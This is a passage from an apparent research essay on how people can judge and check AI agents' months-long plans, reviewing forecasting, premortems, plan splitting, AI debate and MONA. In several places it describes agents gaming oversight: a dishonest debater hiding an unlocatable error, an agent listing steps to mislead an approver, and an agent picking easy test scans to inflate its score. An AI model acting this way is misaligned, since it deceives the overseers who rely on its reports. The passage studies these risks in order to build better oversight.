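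These figures don't show whether the users' decisions were right. Suppose that 95% of an agent's proposed actions are sound. Someone who approves everything unread will be right 95% of the time but catch none of the bad actions. A careful reader who catches half of the bad actions and never refuses a sound one will approve 97.5% of all actions, almost as many as the person who reads nothing. Similarly, frequent interruptions could mean that people are alert to errors or that they have changed their minds about what they want.

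The work was also short. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes.

Some agents have worked for much longer. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines over two weeks. Carlini supervised them largely through automated tests, and warned that the tests had to be nearly perfect or the agents would solve the wrong problem. People have been testing compilers for decades, so good tests already existed. The supervisor has no comparable test for whether an agent chose the right model to enlarge in week eight.

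### What is unknown about months

Nobody in these studies judged a plan that took months to show results. Tasks in the user studies took minutes, the recordings in AgentHorizon averaged twelve minutes, and the compiler took two weeks. Most of the human judges could have done the work themselves, so their errors can't show how much worse people would do without that experience.

It is also uncertain whether these studies overstate or understate how well people would check a three-month programme. Its record would be far longer than any in the studies, and the models' results suggest that relevant evidence becomes harder to find as records grow. But a programme of that length also produces results along the way, such as a dataset that people can inspect or a trained model that they can test, and these could expose mistakes that no one would find by reading a log. The studies of long records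 gave judges the whole record at once, so they don't show how well a person who followed the work week by week would do.

The largest gap is that these studies cover only cases where researchers could tell whether a judge was right, because somebody knew the answer within hours or days, had planted the error, or could check the work against an instruction. If an agent discards the wrong data in week three and the effect appears in week eleven, a reviewer in week four may find a complete record, a sensible process and passing tests, and approve the work. Even in week eleven, researchers would have to work out whether the discarded data had caused the effect before they could score that approval.

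## Choosing, combining and aiding evaluators

If most people judge long plans poorly, an organisation can look for the few who judge them well, average several people's judgments, or give each judge some help. Researchers have tested all three approaches, though rarely on plans that take months to show results.

### A time-span for every job

The psychoanalyst Elliott Jaques claimed that people differ measurably in how far ahead they can work. While advising Glacier Metals, a British maker of metal parts with recurring disputes over pay, he wanted a single measure of how much responsibility a job carries. He chose the job's *time-span of discretion*, the length of the longest task that its holder has to complete on her own judgment.

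Laner, Grossman and Baker tried the method in factories around San Francisco (*Measurement of Responsibility*, 1969). An analyst asks a manager what each of a subordinate's tasks must achieve, when it starts and when it should be finished. The time-span is the length of the longest task. For some jobs done one task at a time, the analyst instead works out how long slightly poor work could go on before the manager noticed. In one example, a clerk should check 30 to 35 invoices a day but manages 28 or 29. The manager needs about four weeks to be sure something is wrong, so the time-span is four weeks.

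Jaques sorted jobs into levels he called strata. *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations* (Worth and Brooks, 1983) lists the strata with the army commands that Jaques matched to them.

| Stratum | Longest task | Army command |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 3 months | Below company level |
| II | 3 months to 1 year | Company |
| III | 1 to 2 years | Battalion |
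| IV | 2 to 5 years | Brigade |
| V | 5 to 10 years | Division |
| VI | 10 to 20 years | Corps |
| VII | Over 20 years | Army |

Jaques believed that people have strata too. Ivanov defends this view in *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy*. On Ivanov's account, each adult has a limit on how far ahead she can plan and carry out goals, and this limit changes predictably with age, regardless of education. Somebody near the top of stratum II at 20 would be near the top of stratum V by 70. If that were right, a laboratory could assess its staff and give three-month plans to people whose limit was well above three months.

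A time-span differs from an experience horizon, however. A manager who receives her first two-year project immediately has a two-year time-span, although she has never seen such a project end. Because the measure uses target dates, her time-span would still be two years even if every project she ran had failed.

### What the time-span studies tested

Most of the evidence concerns pay. Jaques predicted that people in different occupations whose jobs have the same time-span would name similar salaries as fair, and Ivanov reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 between time-span and this "felt-fair" pay. Richardson's *Fair Pay and Work* found a direct relationship at the Honeywell Corporation, and Gould found a high correlation across 37 library posts with time-spans of two weeks to 18 months. *Level of work and felt fair pay* (Carraher and Chait, 1999) found that the amount of work in a job predicted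 its actual pay among 152 public employees.

These results suggest that time-span measures how senior a job is. They provide little evidence about foresight, since senior people could have distant deadlines and high pay whether or not their plans work.

The measure is also unreliable, because it depends on the longest task alone. Laner and colleagues found that running a plant involved no task longer than about a year and a half, but Jaques credited one plant manager with a five-year task in planning and development. An interviewer who missed that occasional work would understate the time-span by 70%. The method was least reliable for wage earners, whose ideas of fair pay also varied most. Laner and colleagues still considered it valuable for managers, because no other method put their responsibility on a single scale.

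Other studies assessed people instead of jobs. Stamp (1988) used a method based on Jaques's theory to assess lower and middle managers, then followed them for four to 13 years. The assessments predicted executive potential with correlations of 0.7 to 0.9, which is remarkably high for a staff assessment. But people can rise through an organisation without judging plans well, and if employers saw the assessments, they may have promoted people because of them. Ivanov also cites a study of family firms in which the difference between the old and new leaders' assessed capability was associated with sales in the third year after the handover. Sales are a more direct measure of results than promotion, but they depend on much besides the leader's judgment.

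None of these studies compared people's verdicts on plans with what the plans achieved. Some people may be able to manage longer work than others, as the theory claims, but nobody has shown that its assessments would identify the better judge of a three-month programme.

### Choosing judges by their forecasts

The Good Judgment Project chose people by their results instead. After each year of its forecasting tournament, it named roughly the most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them into teams together. If luck had produced their records, most would have fallen back towards the average the next year. About 70% stayed in the top group, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting*, and individuals' accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with their accuracy in the next.

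Part of that stability may come from the new superforecasters working with able, motivated teammates, which would have helped almost anyone. The cause hardly matters to an organisation that wants good forecasts, because it can copy both the selection and the teams.

The advantage extended to at least a year ahead on questions about world events, but it may not hold in a fast-changing field such as AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters were further off despite their better general records, though this is only one question.

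To select judges of three-month plans in the same way, a laboratory would need their track records on such plans. Suppose one judge assesses 70% of plans correctly and another 55%, and that they assess separate sets of plans. After ten plans each, the better judge will have the better record only about three-quarters of the time, counting a tie as half. To raise that to 95%, each judge would need to assess about 55 plans. The Good Judgment Project could choose its superforecasters after a year because it asked them about so many events at once.

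Credentials are quicker to check but less informative. In *Forecasting Social Science*, academics predicted research results more accurately than other people, but expertise in the specific field made no difference. DellaVigna and Pope asked academics and several groups of non-experts to predict how well different incentives would motivate people doing a dull typing task. They used measures of effort, confidence and demonstrated ability to select a group of non-experts, who then beat the experts on predictions not used in the selection. A short test with known answers may therefore identify good judges better than a job title does, at least for experiments that take minutes to run.

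### Managers and makers

An overseer's usual work may also affect her judgment. In a 2016 study, Justin Berg, an organisational researcher, asked 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, and compared their predictions with the reactions of 13,248 audience members. People who created acts predicted the success of other people's new acts better than managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own.

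In a laboratory experiment, Berg traced the difference to the two roles. Creators generate and evaluate ideas, while managers mostly evaluate them. However, the creators' advantage shrank if earlier success with poor ideas had given them misleading feedback.

This suggests asking a researcher who designs her own programmes to judge the agent's programme, as long as she did not design it herself. It is also a reason to worry about overseers who stop planning because agents do it for them, since they would gradually become managers in Berg's sense. But audiences react to a circus act as soon as they see it, so Berg's study tests whether people can recognise a good new idea, not whether they can foresee what happens to it over several months.

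### Scoring forecasts before the results arrive

When results are years away, an organisation can't pay forecasters for accuracy in time to motivate them. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues proposed a substitute called *reciprocal scoring*. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and each person's score depends on how closely she predicts the other group's median answer. If she expects the other group to be careful and well informed, her best strategy is to work out the true probability herself. On questions whose answers soon became known, forecasters scored this way did about as well as those scored on outcomes.

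Reciprocal scoring fails when both groups share an error. Suppose both give the three-month programme a 70% chance of success and the true chance is 30%. Everyone who answers 70% gets a perfect reciprocal score. A forecaster who notices the error and answers 30% misses the other group's median by 40 points and loses money, even though her forecast is correct. If the organisers had waited for the result and used the Brier score, her expected error would have been 0.21 and everyone else's 0.37.

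Reciprocal scoring gives a forecaster a reason to leave out anything she thinks the others have missed. This is a serious drawback when reviewing an agent's plan, because the most valuable reviewer may be the only one who has noticed a flaw. The method rewards effort and discourages wild answers, but it can't show whether the forecasters as a group know anything about plans of this length.

### Averaging several judges

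A laboratory that can't identify its best judge can average several. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Let each of k judges have an error with variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the sum of their errors is ks² + k(k − 1)rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

s² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The table shows how much of one judge's error variance remains.

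| Correlation between errors (r) | 2 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges leaves 55% of a single judge's error variance, and no number of judges leaves less than half. Two judges with independent errors would do as well as an unlimited panel whose errors are correlated this way. The typical error falls more slowly than the variance because it depends on the square root, so ten judges make a typical error only about a quarter smaller than one judge's.

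A weaker judge who thinks differently can therefore be worth adding. If the supervisor averages her estimate with that of an equally good colleague whose errors correlate with hers at 0.5, 75% of her error variance remains. The same share remains if she instead averages with a colleague who has twice her error variance but whose errors are independent of hers. This second colleague might come from another field, or have seen long programmes fail for reasons that nobody in the laboratory has encountered.

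For long plans, r may well be high. When nobody on a panel has seen such a plan through, the members can rely on little besides the proposal and the common beliefs of their profession. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, majority votes among five experts were no better than chance at predicting which research idea would win. The laboratory also can't work out r from its judges' agreement alone, so it has to wait for results.

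The same uncertainty affects how the laboratory should use the average. Suppose three judges start from even odds and each moves to 70% because of a separate piece of evidence. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of about 93%, so the average of 70% is too cautious. Some of the Good Judgment Project's best methods pushed average forecasts towards 0% or 100% for this reason. But if all three judges relied on the same paragraph in the agent's proposal, 70% is right, and pushing it higher would make the forecast overconfident.

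Panels of AI judges have the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Even accurate models from different companies made highly correlated errors, so a laboratory gains less than it might expect from asking several of them to assess the same programme.

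### Imagining that the plan has failed

Gary Klein developed the best-known aid for judging plans, the *premortem*. After a team reads a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Each member then writes down possible reasons, and the team uses them to strengthen the plan. The exercise makes it acceptable to voice doubts that people might otherwise keep to themselves.

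Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 with 178 people, who evaluated a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. ISCRAM's *Defining Crisis Management 3.0*, a book of conference abstracts, summarises the experiment. Participants did a premortem, criticised the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, or were in a comparison group. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than any other method. According to Collins's *The premortem*, it reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did, but confidence also recovered most in the premortem group after people suggested solutions.

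The experiment measured participants' confidence and how well they thought they understood the plan, but not their accuracy, so their lower confidence could have been better or worse justified. Judge B in the first section gave 90% to the plans that succeeded and 70% to those that failed. Taking 30 points off every score would lead B to approve only the four plans that succeeded. The same reduction would ruin Judge A's perfect calibration by turning a correct 40% into 10%. Neither judge would get better at telling which plans will succeed.

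Later experiments mostly share this limit. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students about a plan to make everyone at a university change their email password after a possible security breach. Confidence again fell most after a premortem, and the drop was statistically large. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the exercise alone or in groups made no clear difference.

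As Collins explains, a 1989 experiment found that people who imagined an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good. The common claim that the technique makes people 30% better at correctly identifying what will go wrong comes from misreading this result.

One experiment that Collins describes did compare people's warnings with real events. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, based on a historical case. Teams had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes. An expert panel found that teams using a premortem named more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams also named more of the risks that had surprised the people running the original project.

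That is the best evidence that a premortem can improve foresight about a real project, although it comes from a single case. It also measures only whether a team finds the real dangers, and a team that lists more dangers will tend to find more of the real ones. An overseer also has to know which dangers are serious enough to justify refusing the programme.

A premortem can have side effects, too. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The exercise lowered confidence, but people blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. An overseer assessing an agent's plan has less pride at stake, but she might still find it easier to imagine data arriving late than a mistake in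 her own instructions.

### Help from AI

A language model can list possible failures in seconds, or look up how similar plans turned out. The clearest test of whether such help improves people's forecasts is a trial that Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues published in 2025. They had 991 people answer six questions about events a few weeks away. Some people had an assistant that followed superforecasters' methods, some had one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and the rest had a simpler model that offered no forecasts. The first two groups were each roughly a quarter more accurate than the third.

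Surprisingly, the flawed assistant helped too. People may have benefited from its facts or from arguing with it, and ignored its worst advice. But the trial had only six questions, and a single unusual one strongly affected the size of the gain. The assistant could also find relevant figures for the trial, such as exchange rates, but the supervisor's programme lacks such figures.

Organisers of ICLR, a major AI conference, ran a much larger trial in 2025. An AI gave feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen peer reviews, pointing out vague comments and possible misunderstandings. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and readers who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. The trial did not test whether the reviewers' verdicts became more accurate. The papers also described finished work, so judging them required less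 foresight than approving a plan.

An assistant that makes every judge more accurate can still make the panel's average less accurate. Suppose ten unaided judges have errors with a correlation of 0.2, so that 28% of one judge's error variance remains in their average. An assistant then halves each judge's error variance, but the correlation rises to 0.7 because they all consult the same assistant. By the formula above, the average now has 0.5 × 73%, or about 37%, of one unaided judge's error variance. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for a loss of this kind and did not consistently find one, but their participants forecast familiar sorts of events, on which they had their own views. Reviewers of a plan beyond their experience may rely on the assistant more.

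The assistant may also share blind spots with the agent that wrote the plan, especially if both run on the same model. It will then tend to approve of the choices that most need a second opinion. The supervisor can limit the harm with little effort by writing down her own probability and list of likely failures before asking for the assistant's view. Three months later, she could compare both forecasts with the result and begin to learn whether the assistant's help was useful.

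## Splitting a plan into parts and checking it at intervals

An organisation can make its overseer's task easier instead of looking for a better overseer. She can judge each part of a plan separately. She can also approve one part at a time and see its results before approving the next, which replaces one long forecast with several shorter ones.

Suppose an agent proposes a six-month programme to build a model that detects a lung disease in X-rays.

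| Month | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 | Collect scans from several hospitals |
| 2 | Remove everything that could identify a patient, including dates, and delete the originals |
| 3 | Train small models of several designs |
| 4 | Choose the best design |
| 5 | Train a large model of that design |
| 6 | Test it on scans newer than any it learned from |

Suppose first that the training in month five would take 45 days on the laboratory's computers. The supervisor might miss this when reading the whole proposal but could find it with a short calculation if she examined month five by itself.

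Now suppose the computers are fast enough, but month two deletes the dates that month six needs to pick out newer scans for testing. Both stages are sensible, since deleting dates protects patients and hospitals change their machines over time. A reviewer who saw only one of these stages would be right to approve it. The flaw appears only when the two are considered together, and six stages have 15 pairs and 57 combinations of two or more.

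Monthly stages are also twice as long as the projects the supervisor knows. Splitting the programme into 13 two-week parts would make each part no longer than those projects, but would raise the number of pairs of parts to 78.

The chance that all six monthly stages succeed is the chance that month one succeeds, times the chance that month two succeeds given that month one did, and so on. A reviewer who sees only month six might give it a 90% chance, assuming an ordinary set of scans. But the correct figure to multiply by is the chance that month six succeeds with the scans available after month two, which is close to zero.

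Overseers who know each stage's chance of success still can't calculate the whole plan's chance unless they know how the failures are related. If each of six stages succeeds 90% of the time, all six succeed 53% of the time if they fail independently, 90% if they always fail together, and 40% if no two ever fail together.

### Estimating a quantity in parts

Most experiments on splitting judgments have used quantities people could look up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students up to five questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half answered directly, while the rest estimated parts of the answer, such as the population, the percentage who smoked and the number of cigarettes in a pound. The researchers then combined these estimates.

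Estimates built from parts were significantly more accurate than direct estimates in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those built from parts. Splitting helped most on the questions people knew least about, but the resulting estimates could still be far off. In one group, the typical estimate of how many postcards pupils had sent to a radio contest was wrong by a factor of 831 when made directly and 148 when built from parts.

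Nearly 20 years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting a question into parts can also make answers less accurate. They gave 280 people ten questions, six of them about numbers in the millions or billions. The table shows the factor by which typical answers to some of the questions were wrong, where 1 means a perfect answer.

| Quantity | Estimated directly | Estimated in parts |
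|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the United States in a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting helped with five of the six very large numbers and hurt with three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong explain that splitting helps only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors don't all run in the same direction, because such errors multiply, as they do across the steps of a plan. People disagreed about each part of the immigration question as much as they disagreed about the answer, so splitting it only gave them more chances to be wrong. In a 2001 review of this research, MacGregor also recommended splitting only when people are very uncertain about the quantity.

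The participants spent minutes on facts that were already settled, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about foresight. The gains were largest for numbers too big to imagine, whereas a plan's chance of success is always between 0 and 100 percent. The supervisor should expect to benefit from splitting the programme only if she can judge its stages better than the whole. That is plausible for estimating the training time in month five, but less so for predicting whether the chosen design will still work when the model is much larger.

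In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen tested splitting on two real software projects, which had taken 1,340 and 766 hours. Seven teams of professionals each estimated the work in one project as a whole and in the other activity by activity. Their company had completed several similar projects, most of them larger, so this work probably lay within the teams' experience.

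Estimates made by activity were off by an average of 23% on one project and 31% on the other, compared with 45% and 55% for estimates of the whole project. The teams had 90 minutes for the estimates by activity and 60 for the others, which may explain part of the difference. Teams that estimated a whole project accurately seemed to do so by recalling a very similar one. Jørgensen therefore recommends estimating by activity when nobody can recall such a project, as is the case for a supervisor judging a plan longer than any they have carried out.

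Splitting did not make the teams better at judging their own uncertainty. With either method, they were 86% sure on average that the true figure lay within their range, but it did only 43% of the time. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean found the same problem among advanced programming students who predicted their own working times. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the predictions, whether or not the students had split the task.

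### Listing the steps of a task

A milder form of splitting is to list a task's parts and then estimate the whole. Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. People predicted a longer time if they had first listed everyone they planned to buy for, as Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas recount in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*. In an experiment by Forsyth and Burt (2008), people set aside more total time for the parts of a task than for the task as a whole.

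Splitting a long task into short pieces could raise the total time estimate simply because people overestimate short pieces. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks of one to 15 minutes and found that people tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate long ones. Since people usually finish later than they predict, a higher total would tend to be more accurate, even if splitting the task gave them no insight into it.

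The choice of parts also affects time estimates. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long they would need to format a document. Students whose instructions mentioned adding italics and bold type, which is quick, gave shorter estimates than those whose instructions mentioned no particular step. In another experiment, people preparing for a date gave longer estimates if the question mentioned taking off their old clothes than if it mentioned putting on the new ones. The researchers suggest that people imagine the steps that follow the mentioned one more fully than the steps that come before it.

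This is a problem if the agent writes the list. Training that rewards approval could teach an agent to name the quick steps and group the slow ones under a general heading, while keeping every item accurate. The supervisor can partly avoid this by writing her own list before reading the agent's.

Listing steps also seems to help less when a task lies in the distant future, which is when an overseer most needs the help. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reviews evidence for this, and evidence that making a detailed plan sometimes increases optimism. Detail can also make an event seem either more or less likely. The forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's test found a more detailed scenario more likely, but *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which spelling out an event's parts often made it seem less likely, apparently because the description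 became harder to take in.

### Evaluating AI work piece by piece

AI researchers have used splitting to train models on work that is too large for a person to check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People could judge each step without reading the book.

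People read whole books and rated the final summaries. The best model's summaries matched the average human-written one in quality about 5% of the time, and many read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. The model is long out of date, but the difficulty is general. A detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of what happens in chapter 30, and someone judging a summary of chapter 2 cannot know that. The dates in month two are the same kind of detail.

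In *debate*, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and a second AI looks for a claim worth checking and challenges it. The first AI then breaks that claim down further, and they continue until a person can settle the remaining point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large change to a program, which narrows until the judge only has to check which version of a software library is in use.

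Debate could expose both flaws in the X-ray programme. An opponent could point to the 45 days, or quote both the sentence that says to delete the dates and the one that depends on them. The supervisor could confirm either flaw in a minute, but only if the opponent had found it.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

In a debate between two AIs, sometimes both know that an argument is wrong but neither can say where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* after testing debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for it, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post.

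Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the claim is false, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into a thousand ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At most two of these thousand claims are false, and the opponent can't tell which. Whichever range the opponent challenges, the debater splits it again, and the debate will almost certainly end on a true statement.

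A long plan can have the same structure. An experienced reviewer may be confident that a programme with 200 steps will fail, because most such programmes do, but be unable to say which step will go wrong. If the rules require her to identify one, the agent wins.

In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose a part and say whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. If one of a thousand parts is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 99.9% chance of being true. This allows for a flaw somewhere in the argument, and the prover can't gain much by challenging the estimates because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

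Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can answer every smaller question that comes up and its argument is *stable*. Stability means that small doubts about the parts cannot produce a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

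If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. A plan whose six stages must all succeed has a ρ of 6, and one with 60 such stages has a ρ of 60. Long chains are therefore less stable than conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is broken down. With a ρ of 6 and two rounds, the reward is only 1/216, which would be a weak training signal.

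The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct. This is a safe way to fail, but it could rule out many good long plans. The prover is also limited in how finely it can split a claim, because each additional part multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by about eight.

The guarantee is a theorem about problems whose answers someone could in principle verify. It assumes that humans judge the smallest questions correctly and that there is a reliable rule for working out the whole from the parts. In the X-ray programme, the faulty rule is that six sound stages make a sound programme. Every stage can pass while the programme fails, so an estimator that gives each stage a high probability is not wrong about the stages.

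### Correct parts combined into a wrong whole

Bowkis and colleagues consider this combining step the main weakness of existing methods. They study research into whether the next AI system secretly pursues its own goals. An agent might write ten papers that each give some evidence that the system does not. Every paper may be correct, including its stated uncertainty, but the overall verdict may still be badly overconfident if all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how AI systems behave.

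If each of ten papers had a 20% chance of being misleading for separate reasons, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. If they all depended on one theory with a 20% chance of being false, that chance would be 20%. Reading each paper more carefully would not show which case applied. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share more hidden assumptions than human research, because copies of one model share their training and because a larger volume of papers makes the links harder to trace.

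Shared uncertainty can also raise a plan's chance of success. If six stages must all succeed, the programme is more likely to succeed when they all depend on the same assumption than when they are independent, as the 90% and 53% above show. The supervisor needs to know what the stages have in common before she can tell whether multiplying their chances gives an estimate that is too high or too low.

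Bowkis and colleagues also argue that better judges would probably not be enough. Laboratories could select and train reviewers, build displays that highlight important decisions, or use structured group discussion, but these all rely on human judgment, which the researchers consider fundamentally limited. Splitting a plan relies on it too. Somebody has to decide, for example, how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is worthwhile if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole, but say nobody yet knows how often that is the case.

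This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it is strongest for the case discussed, in which a laboratory that wrongly declares a dangerous system safe may get no second chance. By contrast, if the X-ray programme fails, the laboratory loses six months and learns to keep the dates, so imperfect judges who improve with each failure may be good enough.

### When to check

If the supervisor reviews the X-ray programme every month, she has to predict only one month ahead each time. But more reviews take more time. To see the trade-off, suppose each month's work has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that spoils everything after it. Any review finds the earliest mistake, and the team redoes the work from there, with the same risk of new mistakes. Each scheduled review takes a week.

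| Reviews | Expected weeks of repeated work | Weeks of scheduled reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 10.1 | 1 | 11.1 |
| Every three months | 5.8 | 2 | 7.8 |
| Every two months | 4.3 | 3 | 7.3 |
| Every month | 2.9 | 6 | 8.9 |

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a fuller version of this calculation for AI agents in *When Should Users Check?*. They watched eight people supervise agents. Most first checked whether the result looked right, then searched the record from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Their calculation uses the time each of these activities takes and the agent's chance of success at each step. It works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

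The researchers tested it with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks had eight to 16 steps and lasted about four minutes, well within anyone's experience. Compared with a single check at the end, checks at the recommended points reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of the participants preferred them. These checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

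The experiment compared the recommended checks only with a check at the end, so it does not show that people would do worse with checks at regular intervals. It also measured time saved, not whether people became better at spotting mistakes. The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, and that if a person has verified a step, all earlier steps are correct.

The missing dates make that last assumption false. At the end of month two, the supervisor finds a complete set of scans with nothing that identifies a patient, as planned. She approves it, and the reviews in months three, four and five also go well. The problem appears in month six, and someone who trusted the earlier approvals would search for it in the wrong month. Monthly reviews would have shortened the feedback delay for most mistakes, but for this one it would still be four months.

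She could catch it by asking instead, at each review, what every later stage needs from the work just finished. If the agent had to list what each stage uses and what it leaves behind, the dates would appear among the things a later stage uses but not among the things an earlier stage leaves behind. This only works for needs that somebody can state in advance. It would not reveal, for example, that scans from one hospital carry a faint mark that the model will learn to recognise instead of the disease.

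### Early results as a substitute for late ones

Reviews at intervals are useful only if early results indicate how the plan will end. Economists have a formal method for making that prediction. *The Surrogate Index* (2019), by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, combines data from an experiment too recent to have long-term results with data on people outside the experiment whose short-term and long-term results are both known. The researchers use the second data set to find a formula that predicts the final result from early ones, then apply it to everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

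They tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment data from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. This estimate was also more precise than one based on the actual nine-year results, with a standard error 35% smaller.

The method depends on three conditions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Early results must predict final ones in the same way in both sets of data. Finally, the treatment must affect the final result only through the early results that the researchers measured. This last condition failed in a large medical trial around 1990. Two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived heart attacks, but patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who did not.

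A plan that sacrifices early results for later ones fails the same condition. Suppose records of 40 finished programmes show that a model's final accuracy is, on average, 40 points plus 0.6 times its accuracy in month three. An ordinary programme reaches 70% in month three, so the formula predicts 82%. In another programme, specialists spend the first months correcting the labels on the scans. Its model reaches only 50% in month three, so the formula predicts 70%, but the better labels eventually raise its accuracy to 90%. A supervisor who stops every programme with a predicted final accuracy below 75% would stop the better one.

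Milestones also reward the opposite kind of plan, which looks good early because it postpones the difficulties. Players running Rahmandad and Gary's simulated company already tended to choose strategies with quick returns when delays were long, and a fixed target for month three would strengthen that preference.

Adding label quality to the formula would help, but only if the old programmes had measured it and some had tried to improve it. A laboratory may have no finished examples of six-month programmes run by agents. The supervisor can still ask the agent to state beforehand what each month should show, including any poor results it expects. If the plan predicts 50% accuracy and a label error rate below 2% in month three, then accuracy of 50% that month is no reason to stop the programme, but a label error rate of 8% is. She would still have to judge on the first day whether better labels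 are worth three slow months.

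## Training an AI on an overseer's foresight

When developers train an agent, they can reward it for how its work turned out or for how promising each step looked to an overseer. The X-ray programme that begins by correcting labels starts slowly but ends with the better model. An agent rewarded for final accuracy would therefore learn to correct labels. If the reward came instead from an overseer who mistook the slow start for a bad sign, the agent would learn to avoid correcting labels, in later programmes as well as this one.

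Rewarding results is slow. Each round of training on three-month programmes would take three months, even if the laboratory ran thousands of them at once, so ten rounds would take two and a half years. The measured result can also be misleading. If the agent chooses the scans for the final test, it can raise the measured accuracy by choosing easy ones, and training would reward this unless somebody noticed.

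### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent such strategies even when the overseer can't detect them. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the AI to optimize only the current step and relies on the overseer's approval for foresight.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward r(i) at each step i. Training adjusts its choice at that step to maximise the expected value of

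r(i) + γ · r(i + 1) + γ² · r(i + 2) + …

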